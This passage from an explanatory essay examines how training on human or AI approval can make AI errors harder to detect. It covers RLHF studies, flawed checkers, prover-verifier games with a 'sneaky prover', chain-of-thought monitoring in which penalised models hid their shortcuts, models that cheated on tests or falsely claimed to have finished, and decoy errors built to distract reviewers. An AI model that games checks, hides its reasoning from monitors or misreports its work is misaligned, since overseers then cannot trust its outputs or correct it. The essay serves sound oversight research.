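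|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong changes | 50 (5%) | 100 (5%) | 200 (10%) |
| Share of wrong changes that people find | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Reverted changes | 20 (2%) | 40 (2%) | 40 (2%) |
| Wrong changes still in use | 30 | 60 | 160 |

The share of reverted changes is 2% in all three cases. When the number of changes doubles, twice as many wrong changes remain in use, even if quality stays the same. If errors also become harder to notice, more than five times as many remain.

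The company's data fit both explanations. A surge of errors that crashed the product would probably have led to more reverts, so the result is fairly good evidence that loud failures didn't become much more common. It is weak evidence about silent failures, particularly as people were reading less of the code. The timing also weakens the evidence, because output was highest in the last months of the study, and people had at most a month to revert a change merged in April 2026 before the data ended.

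He and colleagues estimate that developers' output of bug fixes grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests in general. The researchers had no data on when the bugs arose, so they couldn't tell whether developers were introducing more bugs or using AI to clear a backlog of old ones.

### Auditing what reviewers accepted

An operator can tell whether a system's outputs are good or its errors are going unnoticed by taking a random sample of accepted outputs and checking them much more thoroughly than the reviewers did. The sample has to include outputs that nobody has questioned, because investigating only complaints, reverts or suspicious cases would reproduce the records' bias toward errors that someone noticed.

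*Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) reports such an audit, using a 21,000-line program written entirely by Claude and transcripts of the sessions in which it was built. Two AI models checked thousands of Claude's statements to its user against the code and other evidence. Between 22% and 23% of Claude's replies contained at least one inaccuracy, not counting proposals for fixes. To test the audit, a person checked 200 statements the models had marked as wrong and 200 they had marked as right. Checking the second group can reveal errors the models missed.

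Leith also found errors that were missing from the usual records for a harmless reason. In 15 of 105 instances of writing code, tests exposed a mistake, and Claude fixed it before saving the change to the project's history. Most of these mistakes were in the tests themselves. The history therefore omits errors that were caught early as well as those that nobody has caught.

For method B, the firm could audit 200 of the 990 totals its reviewers accepted, comparing each with the bank statements. If it found about six wrong totals, as expected, it would estimate that about 30 of the 990 are wrong. Since the reviewers caught 10 of about 40 errors, their detection rate would be about 25%, although with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be from 14% to 42%. This audit would be enough to show that reviewers miss most of B's errors, but finding a clear difference between the escape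 rates of A and B would take about 850 audits of each. Showing that errors are rare enough to stop checking also takes many audits, as calculated earlier.

Auditors miss errors too, so the firm should plant known errors in the sample and measure what share the auditors find. It should also record how each output passed review. If totals that an AI reviewer approved alone are wrong more often than those a person read, the firm knows where to add human review.

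The company that doubled its output could do the same with merged changes from before and after its developers adopted AI. Engineers would test each change without knowing its merge date or whether an AI wrote it. In the invented example, they would find about 9 wrong changes in every 300 still in use if quality had stayed the same, and about 24 if silent errors had increased.

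## Training for answers people can check

Developers can train a model by rewarding answers that a person or an automatic judge approves and penalising rejected ones. This can change both how often the model errs and how easily people notice its errors.

### How approval selects for silent errors

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) illustrates the risk with a software executive who pays developers for changes that reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard and docks their pay for changes that increase it. The developers may fix some faults, but they can earn the same money by letting the software fail without a message. The dashboard then improves while customers have the same problems as before. Over time, customers probably have more problems, because the hidden faults don't get repaired.

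Wentworth argues that training on human feedback works the same way:

1. The model produces many answers, some of them right, some obviously wrong and some wrong but plausible.
2. The judge rejects most of the obvious errors and approves most of the plausible ones.
3. Training makes the approved kinds of answer more common and the rejected kinds rarer.
4. If the model is able to find the right answer to a task, right answers replace the obvious errors. If it isn't, plausible errors replace them.

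The model doesn't need to intend any of this, or even be very capable.

Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 spending totals wrong, and 150 of those errors are obvious. The judge accepts 10% of the obvious errors and 90% of the plausible ones. In the first round of training, the model learns to get half of the 200 right. The other 100 remain too hard for it. On those tasks, the ratio of plausible to obvious errors rises ninefold in each round, because the judge accepts plausible errors nine times as often.

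| Out of 1,000 totals | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 150 | 25 | 4 |
| Plausible errors | 50 | 75 | 96 |
| All errors | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Errors the judge accepts | 60 | 70 | 87 |

The error rate halves to 10%, but the judge approves more wrong totals than before. The developer sees the approval rate rise from 86% to almost 99% and may conclude that only about 1% of totals are still wrong.

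The result depends on how many tasks are still too hard for the model. If the model had learned to do 150 of the 200 tasks, the judge would have accepted about 44 wrong totals after two rounds, fewer than before training. The selection effect therefore does the most harm when a model is pushed to answer questions it can't answer correctly.

One objection is that companies create incentives like the executive's all the time and carry on. Wentworth replies that large organisations do hide problems, and people often learn of them only after a disaster. Another answer is that an ordinary firm seldom has only the dashboard to go on, since customers complain and auditors find discrepancies. Training on approval hides errors from the judge who gives the approval and from anyone with similar blind spots, but other evidence, such as a bank statement, may still reveal them.

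Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for working out which training pressures make a given trait of a model more common. Researchers might use it to estimate how much of an increase in plausible errors comes from the judge's blind spots.

### A test with human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic test of this effect on people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a "reward model" to imitate people's ratings, then train the language model to get high scores from it.

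In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models. One imitated ratings of such arguments, and the other imitated preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programming task they had too few ratings, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in a larger set. This roughly matched the work of their human evaluators, most of whom wrote two or three simple tests for each program.

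Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
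| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% that Wen and colleagues report are in percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators accepted about 60% more wrong outputs in those two comparisons. These increases cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain them. After training, evaluators approved the model's output 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the model gave barely any more correct answers.

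Complacency doesn't explain the result either. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer checking the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training).

Training had changed the errors themselves. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by supporting one option and end by supporting the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs had typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but now some passed every test the evaluator wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. The wrong programs were also more tangled, which made them harder to read. Training had therefore weakened two of the main reasons to expect visible errors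 from method A, which are that reviewers can test a program and that they can read it.

The size of the effect may not apply to current systems. Both models had about 7 billion parameters, which is very small by today's standards, and a reward based on two simple tests encourages programs that pass only simple tests. Three minutes is also too short to read the passage carefully, so evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. But rewarding true correctness instead made the models more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

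### Checks that don't ask for approval

If approval is the problem, developers can reward correct answers directly, as many already do for tasks that a program can grade. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such rewards and the mistakes the checkers make.

| Task | Check | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Maths with a known answer | A program compares the final answers | It rejects a right answer in an unexpected format |
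| Programming | A computer runs the code on tests | It accepts a wrong program that the tests don't expose |
| Formal proofs | A proof checker such as Lean verifies each step | It accepts a valid proof of a statement that doesn't match the problem |
| Medicine, science or open-ended writing | An AI judge applies a list of criteria | It often accepts a wrong answer |

Exact checks exist mainly for the first three kinds of task, and even there they aren't perfect. When rule-based checkers accepted a maths answer, it was right at least 99% of the time, but on average they rejected 7% to 14% of right answers. On general science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of right answers. In a benchmark of software repairs, a persistent attacker found a wrong repair that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

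Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of mistake a checker makes matters more than how often it makes it. Random mistakes mostly slow learning. In one experiment, a small model scored 72.0% on a maths test after training with a checker that gave the wrong verdict on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% with a correct checker. Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger are much worse. When a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

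Some of these failures got past the AI judges but would be obvious to anyone who read the output. One judge approved certain stock openings, and 94% of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". With another, training collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers. The errors that Wen and colleagues found are more worrying for oversight because people missed them.

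A developer could train the model on past years for which auditors have confirmed the spending totals, rewarding it for matching those totals rather than for producing totals that merely look plausible. A contract summary has no single right answer, so training a model to write one usually still requires a judge.

### Prover-verifier games

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to solve school maths problems and rewarded it only for the right final answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. The decline was greatest on problems that the model couldn't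 solve reliably, where a reviewer is most needed.

To keep solutions legible, the researchers set up a game with three roles:

- The helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier.
- The sneaky prover earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
- The verifier, a much smaller model, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

One large model plays both provers, with an instruction that sets its role. In each round, the researchers first train the verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. They then train the provers to convince that verifier. For the next round, they start again from the original models but add the provers' latest solutions to the verifier's training data.

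The sneaky prover finds weaknesses in the verifier, and the next verifier learns from them. The helpful prover then has to write solutions that convince a verifier that is harder to fool. In ordinary approval training, the judge may instead stay the same while the model learns to exploit its weaknesses.

Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. The final trade-off looked like this.

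| Training | Accuracy of the model | How well people could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Lowest | Well |
| Reward for correct answers only | Highest | Poorly |
| Prover-verifier game | In between | About as well as the starting model |

Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax". Some of the loss may come from how they designed the reward. In the version that worked best, a solution that the verifier scored as less convincing than average received a fixed penalty, even if it was correct. This discouraged the helpful prover from using methods that gave right answers but looked odd. A version that put correctness first trained less well.

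They suggest reducing the tax by separating the reasoning a model uses to find an answer from the proof it writes for the checker. The model could then reason however works best and write the proof afterwards. The proof wouldn't have to describe how the model found the answer, as long as it let someone confirm that the answer was right. The model would have to write more, and some answers may have no short proof.

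The size of the verifier also matters. The game worked similarly when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but training became unstable when it had only a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to check. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. A small verifier may also be a better stand-in for a person in a hurry.

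The experiment is encouraging because people benefited from training that used only a small AI judge. But it covered school maths, and the researchers needed the right answers to train both sides. The game also produces a model that is good at writing subtle errors. In a pilot study, contractors found the sneaky prover's solutions harder to judge in later rounds, though the pilot had design flaws.

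### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

A model that can't find the right answer could also decline to give one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that models guess partly because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

Now suppose a wrong answer costs w points. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns more than abstaining when

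p − (1 − p) × w > 0, or p > w / (1 + w)

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, answering is worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right is above 50%, and a 9-point penalty raises that threshold to 90%. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions and has a 95% chance of answering each of 500 correctly, a 70% chance on each of 300 and a 20% chance on each of the other 200.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
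|---|---|---|---|
| None | 725 | 275 | 0 |
| 1 point | 685 | 115 | 200 |
| 9 points | 475 | 25 | 500 |

The largest penalty eliminates more than nine tenths of the errors, but also 250 right answers. How high the penalty should be depends on the stakes. The earlier threshold for abstaining, a 1.7% chance of an escaped error, corresponds to a penalty of 59 points if nobody reviews the answers. At that penalty, the model in this example would answer none of these questions, so the firm might as well not use it for them.

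The calculation also assumes that the model can estimate how likely it is to be right. In Ahuja's tests on summaries of financial filings, stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. With confidence like that, a penalty would remove about the same proportion of right and wrong answers.

A more serious problem is that the grader has to notice the errors. If the grader catches only a share d of them and rewards the rest as right, answering is worthwhile when

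p + (1 − p) × (1 − d) − (1 − p) × d × w > 0

With a penalty of 9 and a detection rate of 25%, the confidence threshold for answering falls from 90% to 60%. At a detection rate of 10%, the threshold is zero, so the model should always guess. A model could also learn to abstain where its errors would be obvious and guess where they would be plausible. Abstention rewards therefore work best with exact checks, and they can't make up for a judge who misses most errors.

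### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reviewer can find things in this text that aren't in the answer. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that a weaker model could read a stronger one's reasoning and detect reward hacking, which means satisfying the grader without doing the task as intended. Using such a monitor in training to penalise whatever it found helped when the training was light. With more intensive training, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, models learned to hide their intentions from the monitor.

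Google did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small, and no production model came out of it.

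During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning might have thought that the penalty was working.

Those last two figures are shares of the shortcuts, not of all outputs. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Mentioned shortcuts would have fallen from about 89 to 80, and the penalty, which was meant to discourage shortcuts, would have roughly quadrupled the unmentioned ones, from 11 to 46.

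In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This supports the idea that the penalty caused the change. But the evidence is only one small run with one comparison, and the measures are indirect, since a solution can have features associated with a shortcut without being one. The run also doesn't show whether people found the final answers harder to check.

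Dragan and Popa present the case as a reason for Google's policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Mowshowitz defends the same rule more generally, arguing that developers should train on the output alone and keep their methods of detecting misbehaviour out of the reward. Wentworth's executive could have followed this rule by paying for fewer customer complaints and leaving the error messages alone. The rule doesn't remove all pressure on the reasoning, because training on outputs may also change the reasoning behind them, but it avoids directly rewarding a model for writing less about its shortcuts.

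### Work that nobody can easily grade

Some of the work that AI companies most want to automate has few exact checks. One example is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. Under one plan, AI agents would do a growing share of this research, including judging whether the next generation of agents is safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if no agent tries to sabotage it.

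The part of their argument that concerns visibility runs as follows:

1. Some research tasks have no clear criteria for success, and people judge the results in systematically flawed ways. One such task is deciding what an experiment on a weaker model implies about a stronger one.
2. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve.
3. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining ones concentrate where reviewers are weakest.
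4. Later experience may not expose these mistakes in time, because a company could deploy a dangerous system on the strength of a wrong assessment.

Experiments on much simpler tasks support the first premise. People often failed to notice when a step was missing or a figure violated a definition, and safety research presumably contains many errors of both kinds.

The second premise is only partly true. Developers also train agents on maths and programming tasks with exact checks, and the resulting skills may carry over to research. Bowkis and colleagues answer that nobody can confirm this without a way to grade the research. Human researchers also depend on reviewers' approval, so people and AI differ in degree in this respect. The difference may still be large, because training can apply the pressure to win approval over many examples.

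Wen and colleagues provide direct evidence for the third premise, but it concerns the mix of errors, not their number. In their experiment, the share of errors that reviewers missed was about 1.5 to 1.6 times as large after training. If training had also cut the error rate by more than about 38%, reviewers would have missed fewer errors in total on all three measures. The conclusion that automated research would contain more undetected errors than human research therefore also requires that agents don't become accurate enough to make up for the lower detection rate.

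Bowkis and colleagues cite current models' behaviour on impossible programming tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. This is good evidence that models still produce false successes when they can't do a task. It is weaker evidence of whether people can spot them, because the researchers knew the tasks were impossible and therefore that any claim of success was false.

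The fourth premise separates safety research from most office work. A wrong spending total will probably conflict with the bank statements eventually, and the firm can then correct it. If a company wrongly concludes that a powerful system is safe, it may not be able to correct the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues also warn about combining results, because research agents, like AI reviewers, may make the same mistakes. Suppose ten papers each support the claim that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, the chance that all are wrong could be as high as 20%, compared with about one in ten million if their errors were independent. A reviewer who checks each paper separately may not notice that they share this assumption.

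The argument gives good reason to expect errors to become harder to see, but nobody has measured how large the effect would be in real research. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment in which an agent hides errors in a set of papers and another team looks for them with AI help, which would show which kinds of error evade review. But errors that an agent hides on instruction may differ from those that training produces unintentionally. Wen and colleagues tested a detection method based on a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on errors that arose from ordinary training. A more realistic test, which Bowkis and colleagues also suggest, would use finished research projects whose results the agents haven't seen.

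### Decoy errors

A developer might try to reverse the selection effect by rewarding a model when reviewers catch a large share of its errors. The model could then learn to make decoys, which are errors that reviewers find easily.

Reviewers catch 10 of method B's 40 wrong totals. Suppose training adds 60 obvious errors and reviewers catch them all. The detection rate rises from 25% to 70% because reviewers now catch 70 of 100 errors, but they still miss the same 30 wrong totals. At 10 minutes per correction, the firm also spends 600 minutes fixing the added errors.

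The developer can avoid this by rewarding correct answers most, visible errors less and silent errors least. Adding a decoy to an otherwise correct answer then always lowers the reward. But decoys could still raise the reward in longer work, such as a report with several figures. Suppose the model loses 1 point for each error that reviewers catch and 10 for each silent error that a later audit finds. If a decoy makes reviewers feel they have found the problem, and so lowers the chance of an audit finding a silent error from 50% to 30%, the model loses 1 point for the decoy, but its expected loss from the silent error falls by 2.

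This remains a theoretical risk. Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover shows that training can change the kind of errors a model makes, but they rewarded the prover for wrong answers, which few developers would do in a product. A sudden rise in easy mistakes on tasks that the model used to do well would be a warning sign. The developer can also use a thorough audit to compare escape rates before and after training, as long as the audit's results don't feed back into the reward.
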